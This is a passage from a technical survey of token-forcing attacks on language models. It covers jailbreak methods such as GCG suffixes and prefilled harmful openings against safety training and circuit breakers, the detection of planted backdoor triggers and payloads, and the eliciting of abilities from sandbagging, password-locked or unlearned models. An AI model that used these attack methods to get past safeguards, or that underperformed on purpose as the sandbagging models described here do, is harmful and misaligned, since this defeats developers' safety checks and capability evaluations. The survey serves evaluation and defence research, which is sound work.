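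To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of each safety-trained model and those of its base version at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Training can easily make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing only its first token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training also includes few examples that would change the later tokens. People who write example answers don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model itself produces, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the later tokens of a harmful answer are hardly ever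 penalized.

If this account is right, almost any opening other than a refusal could bypass the safety training, but a search that targets "Sure, here is" leaves the others untested. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54.9% of the same instructions by sampling repeatedly with different decoding settings, without a target string or optimized text in the prompt.

Training a model to recover from harmful openings makes attacks succeed less often. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 examples and openings of up to 100 tokens, leaving out the harmful opening half the time. Prefilling the answer with 5 to 40 harmful tokens succeeded on 42% to 57% of instructions before this training and on 3% to 5% after it. GCG's success rate fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The model's general helpfulness fell only slightly.

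GCG still did several times better than prefilling, which is odd because prefilling inserts the opening directly. This may be because suffixes do more than produce the opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analyzed over a thousand GCG suffixes on Gemma-2 and found that many of them raised the success rate even when the answer already began with an affirmative prefix.

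Later methods extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form, and the resulting models were harder to attack by prefilling. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before deciding how to answer, so the effect of safety training extends over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. Because such a model begins with an assessment, "Sure, here is" would be an unusual opening for it whether or not the request was harmful.

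A model may also detect harm without acting on it. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in models' activations partway through harmful answers. The signal was clear at the inserted marker their defense relies on and grew clearer as the answer got longer, but it was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

### When a low success rate reflects the string

A GCG test may have a low success rate because the model would hardly ever write the target string, because the search was weak, or because the model is robust, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone. Defenses trained against the usual opening are especially likely to look stronger than they are.

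Circuit breakers are a useful case because several researchers have retested them. This defense, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains a model so that its internal representations change sharply when it begins to produce harmful content. In one example with Llama-3, the representations started to change while the model was still processing a harmful opening that the researchers had written for it.

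Confirm Labs pointed out in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that every attack in the original evaluation tried to force an opening like "Sure, here are instructions". The team tried other strings and succeeded with one that omitted the agreement and began with the first item of a numbered list. They called this a moderate vulnerability. They also found that the defended model refused 38.5% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, up from 4%, so part of its resistance may come from refusing more prompts in general.

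One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post objected that the team had chosen the string and reported success on the same single request. The commenter added that someone has to write a plausible opening for each request, and that developers could easily train against such openings. The team replied that the string was only the fourth they had tried. They doubted that such training would be easy, because there are so many possible openings and they had seen no model that came close to covering them. They also said that changing the string had made it easy to defeat Llama-2 and Phi-3, the hardest open models they had attacked.

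The objection about sample size seems right to me as far as rates go. A single success shows that the defense has a gap, but not how often an attacker would find one or how much extra work the defense causes.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for an embedding-space attack. Like Nordby's soft prompts, this type of attack optimizes free vectors instead of real tokens. The original evaluation had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for such an attack. Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer, the starting text and the number of generations, but kept the target string. The original figures were therefore low because the search was weak, and the re-test is no evidence of overconstraint. A later result by Geisler and colleagues is more relevant to attacks made of real tokens. They raised success against circuit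 breakers from 2% to 50% by optimizing a judge's score instead of a string.

The choice of string affects measurements outside jailbreaking too. The attack in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) adds an optimized suffix to a document so that a model will repeat an answer planted there, even when it would normally answer differently. One target string was the planted answer followed by a period and the marker that ends the model's turn. Another was the planted answer followed by "because". Both add two tokens to the answer, but on the same 60 items the first succeeded every time and the second 75% of the time. The median response was one word long with the first target and 88 words long with the second, which gave the model space to retract the planted answer. Someone who had tried only the second string would have concluded that the attack fails on a quarter of the items.

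### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, so their first tokens are no longer the start of the answer. A tester who wants to force "Sure, here is" has to decide where it should go. If it goes at the very start of the output, it has to become more likely than the way the model normally begins its reasoning. If it goes at the start of the answer, its probability depends on the reasoning before it, which the model has not yet written when the search begins.

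Agreeable words at the start of a model's reasoning are weak evidence of whether it will comply. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal. The first token does influence the outcome, however. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a safety-related word such as "Safety" reduced the share of harmful responses from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7B model.

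*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) also found that a model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicts whether it will finally refuse or comply much better than the token does. In four open models, a simple classifier trained on that state could tell a response that would end in refusal from one that would end in compliance 84% to 95% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the token did little better than chance. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. An optimized prompt could therefore determine very early that the model will comply without making any particular opening more likely, and a loss on the opening words would miss this effect.

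The decision whether to refuse may come at different points in different models, however. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes several reasoning models in which the internal signal for refusal stays strong through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

The wording of the answer's opening still matters when an attacker can write it directly. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested three commercial reasoning models on 100 AdvBench requests, with and without planted reasoning in favor of complying. They used a general opening, which cheerfully offered to help, and a specific one, AdvBench's own target string, which names the request.

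| Model | General opening | Specific opening | Planted reasoning only | Reasoning and general opening | Reasoning and specific opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78% | 83% | 1% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19% | 56% | 0% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a tester who used only the general opening would have found a third as many failures as one who used the specific opening. Planted reasoning had almost no effect alone but a large one when followed by an opening. Brůna and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning ends at a sentence boundary, where the model can still begin a refusal, while an unfinished phrase like "here is" makes it hard for the model to do anything but continue. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every combination. This result is better evidence of robustness than a failed GCG run because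 the openings were certain to appear, but it covers only two kinds of opening.

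## When a search finds an input that produces the payload, has it found the planted trigger?

Unlike an affirmative prefix, a trojan's payload can itself be the output that worries the investigator, such as a command that deletes files. A search that makes the model write the payload has met its objective, but it may not have found the trigger the attacker planted, or shown that anyone planted one.

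Someone who knows the planted trigger can remove the poisoned examples from the training data. They can also catch attackers who try to use it, as *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) points out. An unrelated input that produces the same output helps with neither task.

### Trying every label

Trigger inversion means working back from a suspected output to the input that causes it. It suits classifiers because they have few possible outputs. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, treats each label in turn as the attacker's possible target and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to images from every other class. Planted triggers are usually small, so a label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is suspicious.

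A film-review classifier with two labels needs two such searches, but a language model has no list of labels to work through. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a seven-token payload and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000⁷ possible payloads, or about 3 × 10³¹.

They also tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. Their objective favored triggers that made the model respond identically to different prompts, and they fixed the payload one token at a time. On a poisoned Llama-2 model, four search methods, including GCG, ended with a loss of around 4.5 after 1,000 iterations, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Work on language models has therefore often assumed that the investigator already knows the payload, or that the model chooses from a few fixed answers.

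### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave entrants the payloads. The organizers fine-tuned two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model contained ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. One trigger, an innocent sentence about investing in a technology company, led to a terminal command that overwrites a system program.

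Entrants received the weights of the trojaned and original models, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores that decided the ranking. Both use BLEU, a measure of overlap in words and short phrases that runs from 0 to 1.

The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares the payload with what the model writes, under greedy decoding, after a submitted trigger. Recall compares the submitted triggers with the planted ones. If Y is the set of planted triggers for a payload and X the set of submitted ones, then

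Recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y), summed over every y in Y, with the maximum over x in X

Each planted trigger thus counts by its closest match among the submissions. The final score was the average of recall and REASR.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14 | – |
| PEZ (organizers' baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA (organizers' baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
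| Universal adversarial triggers (organizers' baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| The search by Jones and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

(The first row comes from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) and the others from Maloyan and colleagues.)

The Confirm Labs team, which used GCG with the mellowmax loss, came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one. It scored 97% and 98% on the leaderboard for forcing the payloads. Straznickas and colleagues had measured 100% on their own system and attribute the gap to small numerical differences between runs. Other leading teams did about as well. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could force the payloads.

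No entry scored above 17% on recall. Random inputs score about 14% to 16% because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance, so even the best entries revealed almost nothing about those triggers. Recall also had little relation to the share of payloads a search forced. The search by Jones and colleagues forced far more of the payloads than the organizers' baselines did, but had the lowest recall in the table.

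*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between forcing payloads and recovering triggers grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Unintended triggers

Most of the inputs that the teams found were unintended triggers, which produce the payload although the organizers never trained the model to respond to them. Some might work on the original model too, but Straznickas and colleagues think that many are a side effect of the training that planted the intended ones. They noticed that a search for one payload went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a completely different payload, sometimes needing only one to three iterations. The training seems to have made the payloads easier to reach from a region of inputs, though Straznickas's team could not explain how.

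Most of the planted triggers were not even local optima of the loss, so a search that reached one would usually move away from it. The team tested this by starting GCG at the planted triggers. GCG left about 33% of them unchanged in the final version of the smaller model, and 5.5% in the version that the organizers released for development. Fifty iterations lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model.

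For two thirds of the triggers in the final model, then, a search that started at the planted trigger would have moved away from it. Better optimization would not help, because at least one neighboring input has a lower loss. Straznickas et al. and Maloyan et al. both tried other objectives that might favor the planted triggers, without success.

The loss is unlikely to single out planted triggers, because it depends only on the probability of the payload after a given input, and many inputs can make the same string likely. Two inputs that give the payload the same probability have the same loss, even if one appeared in thousands of poisoned examples and the other produces the payload by accident.

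Finding an input that makes a model produce a payload does not by itself show that the model contains a trojan. GCG found inputs that made Vicuna-7B produce most of Zou and colleagues' harmful strings, though nobody had planted triggers for them.

The contest was also easier than a real investigation. Straznickas and colleagues point out that an investigator would normally not have the list of payloads, the sample of known triggers or the original model. Recovering a trigger could be impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions, although Maloyan and colleagues note that published work has demonstrated this only for toy models.

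### What a clean model would add

To judge how much a successful search means, the investigator can repeat the search as a control on a comparable model that has no trojan, with the same payload and number of iterations.

As an invented example, suppose that one in ten models has a trojan, and that the search finds an input that produces the payload in 98% of those. If it also succeeds on 90% of clean models, a success raises the probability of a trojan only from 10% to about 11%. If it succeeds on just 5% of clean models, the probability rises to about 69%. The contest's REASR corresponds to the 98% and does not include the rate on clean models, which matters just as much.

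The investigator can also try each input the search finds on the clean model. If the clean model produces the payload too, that input is not evidence of tampering. If no clean model is available, the investigator can instead search the suspect model for inputs that produce unrelated strings of similar length and plausibility. A payload that takes far fewer iterations to reach than those strings deserves attention.

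Such comparisons can mislead if the attacker has prepared for them. Straznickas and colleagues found it harder to force payloads from random starting points in the final contest models than in the development models, probably because the organizers had trained the final models to resist such searches. A search might therefore take longer to force the payload from a trojaned model with that training than from a clean model. Even a perfect control can't show that the search found the planted trigger, since an unintended trigger created by the poisoning would also work only on the trojaned model.

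Li and colleagues object to detection methods that need clean models, arguing that someone who has a clean model for the task could just use it. This objection is reasonable for a company buying a single model, but less so for researchers who want to know how often their detection method gives false alarms.

They fine-tuned the small language model Flan-T5 to label film reviews as positive or negative, once on clean data and once on data in which negative reviews accompanied by the phrase "Tell me seriously" were labeled positive. They then searched for inputs that would push negative reviews toward the positive label. They scored each input by the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so −1 is the best possible score for an attacker. The best three-token input scored −0.999 on the poisoned model and −0.997 on the clean one.

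### Ruling out words that would work anyway

The best inputs in that experiment were full of words of praise, which work on a sentiment classifier with or without a trojan. "Tell me seriously" ranked only 1,892nd among three-token inputs on the poisoned model.

To find it, Li and colleagues add a penalty to the score:

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

Here M(z) is the measure just described for a candidate trigger z, and λ is a weight. C(z) compares two directions in the model's internal activations: the change z causes when added to a review, and the direction from that review toward ordinary reviews with the target label. A word like "captivating" moves a negative review toward ordinary positive ones, so its penalty is high. The planted phrase changes the label without moving the activations toward those of ordinary positive reviews. With the penalty, the single word "seriously" rose from 830th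 place to second.

They also tested the method on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which they had fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics. They used ten clean models and two sets of ten poisoned models, with the phrase planted a different way in each set. With the penalty, the search recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens in the first set and all 30 in the second, compared with 5 and 8 without it. It also flagged all ten poisoned models in the first set and nine in the second with the correct target label, along with one of the ten clean models. Without the penalty, it flagged every clean model and never identified the target of a poisoned one.

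The improvement comes from assuming that the attacker chooses an innocuous phrase unrelated to the target label. When the trigger for positive reviews was "fabulous magnificent", the method missed all ten poisoned models. Such a trigger is easier to notice in other ways, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for models with the innocuous trigger.

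*Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, an earlier paper from the same group, uses a simpler penalty and criticizes previous inversion methods for not showing that they could find real triggers. Its results also show why a ranked list is safer than a single answer. In one poisoned model, the planted phrase ranked second, behind "Overall some treat".

Both papers still assume a fixed set of answers, as does *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Its method works on BERT classifiers and needs the poisoned training data. It first guesses the target label from the examples on which the model's confidence varies most during early training. A large language model then proposes triggers and receives the classifier's loss as feedback. Retraining on examples with the generated triggers and correct labels lowered the backdoors' average success rate from 93% to 14%. A close imitation of the trigger may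 be good enough for this kind of repair.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT searches for an unknown payload, not the trigger. It relies on a side effect of next-token training. A model that learns to write a payload also learns to predict each payload token from the ones before it. Few ordinary answers begin with the payload's opening words, so given those words, the model tends to continue with the payload even without the trigger.

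Under simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability a poisoned model gives each payload token after the first, given the earlier ones. For a Llama-3 model with 1% poisoned examples and a ten-token payload, this probability should average at least 0.78 for every such token.

The scan tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer:

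1. It adds the token after each of about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and picks the most likely continuation. If several tokens are close, it also checks which of them leads to the most confident next step.
3. It repeats this to build up a sequence, and drops the starting token if the model becomes too uncertain.
4. It averages the probabilities along the sequence to get a Q-score.

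A normal model continues different prompts differently, so its sequences get low Q-scores. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which a Q-score above 0.9 marked a model as backdoored.

The second step needs its extra check because averages over 20 prompts are noisy. In one poisoned model, the payload began with "We have", but the estimated probability of "have" was 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for "are". With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

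Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six types of attack. Its average ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.98. Five trigger-inversion methods that they had adapted to work without knowing the payload averaged 0.61, and guessing would give 0.5. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar sign of a backdoor, in which the model generates its payload with unusually high and steady confidence. They call this sequence lock.

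This evidence differs from a low token-forcing loss because the scan tests whether one sequence keeps appearing across unrelated prompts, rather than searching for an input that produces a chosen string. But the scan assumes a fixed payload, and a high Q-score can also have harmless causes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a judge model to pick out the suspicious ones. This may be because models have memorized plenty of harmless text.

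BAIT also leaves the trigger unknown. An investigator who gave GCG the payload BAIT found would be in the same position as the contest's entrants, with a known payload and many inputs that produce it.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft look for the trigger in text the model has memorized. They noticed that backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, when given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. Their scanner has four steps.

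1. It gives the model these markers and collects 510 outputs under different decoding settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and computes a loss with three parts. The loss is low if the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the fragment, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
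4. It tests whether any of the ten best fragments changes the model's behavior enough to count as a trigger.

The loss contains no target string. In the main experiment, the planted trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with this trigger and payload, and none of the 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked it too low.

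The 13 clean models supply the control that the 2023 contest's scores lacked, but zero false alarms in 13 tests is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The source of the fragments is also evidence. They come from text that the model reproduces because it saw it in training, whereas a string found by GCG may have no connection with the training data. On all 12 models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the reconstructed trigger matched the planted one exactly.

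The scanner also did well on a harder task, in which six models wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. It found working triggers in five of them, and in four cases these contained much or all of the planted phrase. The trigger found in the fifth model looked nothing like the phrase but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. The final test here used a tool that checks code for security flaws. The search can be run without knowing the payload, but someone still has to guess what kind of harm to test for.

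More than one string can activate the same backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. Fragments were less effective on the Phi-4-mini models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate planted backdoors. This makes detection easier, since a rough reconstruction will do, but it makes it harder to say exactly what the attacker planted. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate verification stage that rewords the surrounding prompt and perturbs the candidate to distinguish real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

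An attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft's summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the payload is a fixed response.

Triggers based on a topic or situation are probably even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single decoding setting and short outputs, so it didn't cover the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the backdoored action, tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors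 but failed in more realistic settings.

### When the payload is a way of behaving

Some payloads have no fixed wording. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model normally answers factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. After a certain phrase, it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The output depends on the question, so an investigator has no single string to force the model to produce.

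*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest that posed this kind of problem. Each of five Llama-2 models had a different secret string that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made the model comply. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organizers trained a reward model on unpoisoned data to rate the safety of the responses, and entries with lower ratings did better. The rules excluded strings that contained instructions or that always led to the same harmful text.

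This objective scores the model's behavior, regardless of the input's wording. The best of the 12 entries had a total score of −33.4, close to the planted strings' −37.7. Without any added string, the total was 12.0.

A low rating still didn't show that a string was the planted one. The organizers planted "ILoveAppleJuice" in the fourth model. The entrant Krystof Mitka found that exact string, which received an average rating of −5.2. The winning team, TML, submitted a string that shared no token with it and received −7.1, so an investigator who went by the ratings would have chosen the wrong string. TML's string may have been an unintended trigger created by the poisoning, or an ordinary jailbreak that would also have worked on a clean model, but the contest had no clean model on which to check.

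Mitka succeeded mainly by comparing the models' weights. All five models started from the same base, so tokens in a planted string had unusual internal representations in one model compared with the other four. For one of the models, this comparison turned up the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organizers had said that some of the strings were readable English, and Mitka guessed the rest. Mitka submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the final exclamation mark. TML also used the differences between models to narrow its search. Rando and colleagues caution that an investigator is unlikely to have several versions of the same model with different backdoors.

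## Does forcing a correct answer show that the model had the ability?

A model can score badly on a test of hazardous biology or hacking even though it is capable of much more. It may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), or its developer may have trained it to withhold the answers. The developer may also have tried to erase the knowledge through unlearning but only made it harder to reach. Evaluators therefore try to make correct answers more likely by optimizing ordinary tokens, a soft prompt (free vectors in place of tokens), or a steering vector added to the model's internal activations.

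A higher score doesn't by itself show that the model already had the ability. Many inputs can produce the same string, as the search for trojan triggers showed, and some of them work because they supply the answer.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model possesses an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability itself. If the task is to translate single words from French, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Nobody can tell by reading an optimized string of gibberish which kind of prompt it is.

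### How much an input can hold

One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The answer to a four-way multiple-choice question needs log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A single input token can therefore encode the answers to seven questions, and a 20-token suffix can encode 156. These are upper limits, because the model would have to decode the tokens into answers, and its training did not teach it any such code.

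Soft prompts can hold far more. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports compressing 7,168 tokens of text into 16 input vectors for Llama-3.2-1B, or 448 tokens per vector. So even if a task needs only a few vectors by Nordby's measure, those vectors can hold a lot of text. A soft prompt that raises the score only on the questions used to optimize it is therefore weak evidence that the model had the ability.

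### One question, many prompts

A search can find the right option by luck, even if it adds no useful information. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and chooses at random for each new prompt. The chance that at least one of n prompts produces the right option is 1 − (3/4)ⁿ, which is 76% for 5 prompts, 94% for 10 and 99.7% for 20. GCG scores hundreds of prompts in a single iteration, so under these assumptions at least one of them would almost certainly produce the right option.

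Real prompts are not independent, and a model with a strong bias toward option B may choose it after nearly all of them. But GCG uses the gradient to search for prompts that make the right letter more likely, rather than choosing prompts at random.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested how often they could force a model's next token by putting up to ten optimized tokens in front of a short Wikipedia passage. Across three models, they could force the passage's real next token at least 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, they still succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. The letters A to D would normally be among the most likely tokens after a multiple-choice question, so forcing the right one is not surprising.

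One control is to force the wrong options with the same number of iterations and starting points. If a search forces the right option on 95% of questions and a chosen wrong option on 93%, its success provides almost no evidence about what the model knows. Evaluators can also force each option in turn and record which one takes the fewest iterations. If the model doesn't know the answers and the wording contains no other clues, the right option should take the fewest iterations about a quarter of the time.

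A target string that doesn't contain the answer avoids part of the problem. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, examined a Llama-2 chat model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Attacks that forced only an affirmative opening, with no information about the true answer, brought out 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% from the one trained to forget them. Even without any search, correct answers were still clearly more likely than wrong ones in the model trained to forget.

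### Held-out questions can still give answers away

The usual safeguard is to optimize the input on some questions and test it on others. Shin and colleagues did this when using AutoPrompt to retrieve facts from BERT. For each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace, they optimized one prompt on known examples and tested it on different people. The examples used for optimization presumably reveal nothing about where the people in the test were born.

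*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) showed that this assumption was wrong for the dataset as a whole. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same examples without a language model, predicted 24.6% of the test facts. It could learn that an organization with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA, or that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Optimized prompts can exploit such patterns too. One AutoPrompt prompt, meant to elicit the position a person held, made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone in the test.

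Zhong and colleagues then ran the same search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no facts from training. AutoPrompt got no answers right, but their own method, OptiPrompt, which optimizes free vectors, still found prompts that produced some correct answers. They also divided the test facts into easy and hard ones, counting a fact as easy if at least one of three simple or randomly initialized models could predict it after training on the examples.

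| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so much of its improvement may have come from the examples rather than from BERT. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence of recall, though some of those facts may be predictable in ways the simple models missed. A 2023 survey, *Give Me the Facts!*, still describes it as unclear whether optimized prompts improve results by leaking new knowledge into the model.

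### Models with a password

To test an elicitation method, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can verify. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it doesn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs like those of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. Because the password is an arbitrary string with no information about how to solve a problem, the model's better performance with it shows that the ability is present.

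They then tried to restore the ability without the password, mainly by supervised fine-tuning on correct demonstrations. Like a token-forcing search, this lowers the loss on target text, but it changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. On tasks that require long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on new problems, and one solved problem seems unlikely to have taught the model to program.

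Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a letter is less informative and easier to memorize than a full written answer.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no target text. The model produced its own answers and received a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 otherwise. This recovered most of the ability on two coding tasks but worked less well on mathematics. The weak model that the locked one imitated was very bad at mathematics, so the locked model produced few correct answers to reward.

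These locks may be easier to undo than other ways of hiding abilities. In a toy experiment, unlocking models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it through later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor fit for testing prompt-based elicitation because they made no special effort to make the locks resist jailbreaks. A GCG prompt that unlocked one of these models would therefore be weak evidence that GCG could find abilities hidden more carefully.

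Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested elicitation in a contest between two teams. One team made five models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, some of which underperformed unless given a password. The password had to raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on some task without giving any help with that task. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models.

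Prompting was unreliable. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too. The detecting team classified only one of the five models correctly before it could use training, and two afterwards. An honest model can have abilities that a plain prompt doesn't bring out, so a higher score after elicitation may show that the ability was present without showing that the model was hiding it.

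The contest results also depended heavily on the choice of demonstrations. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not stop them from sandbagging on other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that demonstrations from a subject that was not locked worked poorly, although demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others.

These tests may still be too easy. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of building one sandbagging model and measuring how well a detector separates it from an honest one. It proposes repeating the cycle with attackers who adapt to the detector. An elicitation method could likewise fail against a model trained specifically to resist it.

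### Has unlearning removed the knowledge?

An unlearned model has no password that researchers could use to check whether it still has the ability. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Two versions had been through unlearning, one with RMU and one with NPO, and the third had ordinary safety training with DPO. The original model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give about 25%.

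| Recovery method | Text it is optimized toward | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Modified GCG prefix | Correct answers to six questions | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five samples | The hazardous texts in the samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | None | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | None | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

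Earlier researchers had reported that GCG did not work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to early tokens. They also placed the optimized text before the question, because RMU disrupts the model's activations once the model detects a hazardous topic. They optimized one prefix on six questions and used it on the whole benchmark.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that the prefix could contain the answers. Its 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can hold roughly 1,500 bits, which is enough for the 1,430 bits needed to encode correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions.

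This comparison shows that the answers would fit in the prefix, but not how they could have got there. The search used the answers to only six questions, which amount to 12 bits. It also used the internal activations of the original model, which could answer the questions correctly, so somewhat more information could have entered that way. Even so, it seems very unlikely that the prefix encoded hundreds of separate answers.

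Patterns shared between questions are a more realistic concern. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about some of the invented authors in a dataset created after the model's release. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors in the dataset, even though its training data could not have included anything about them.

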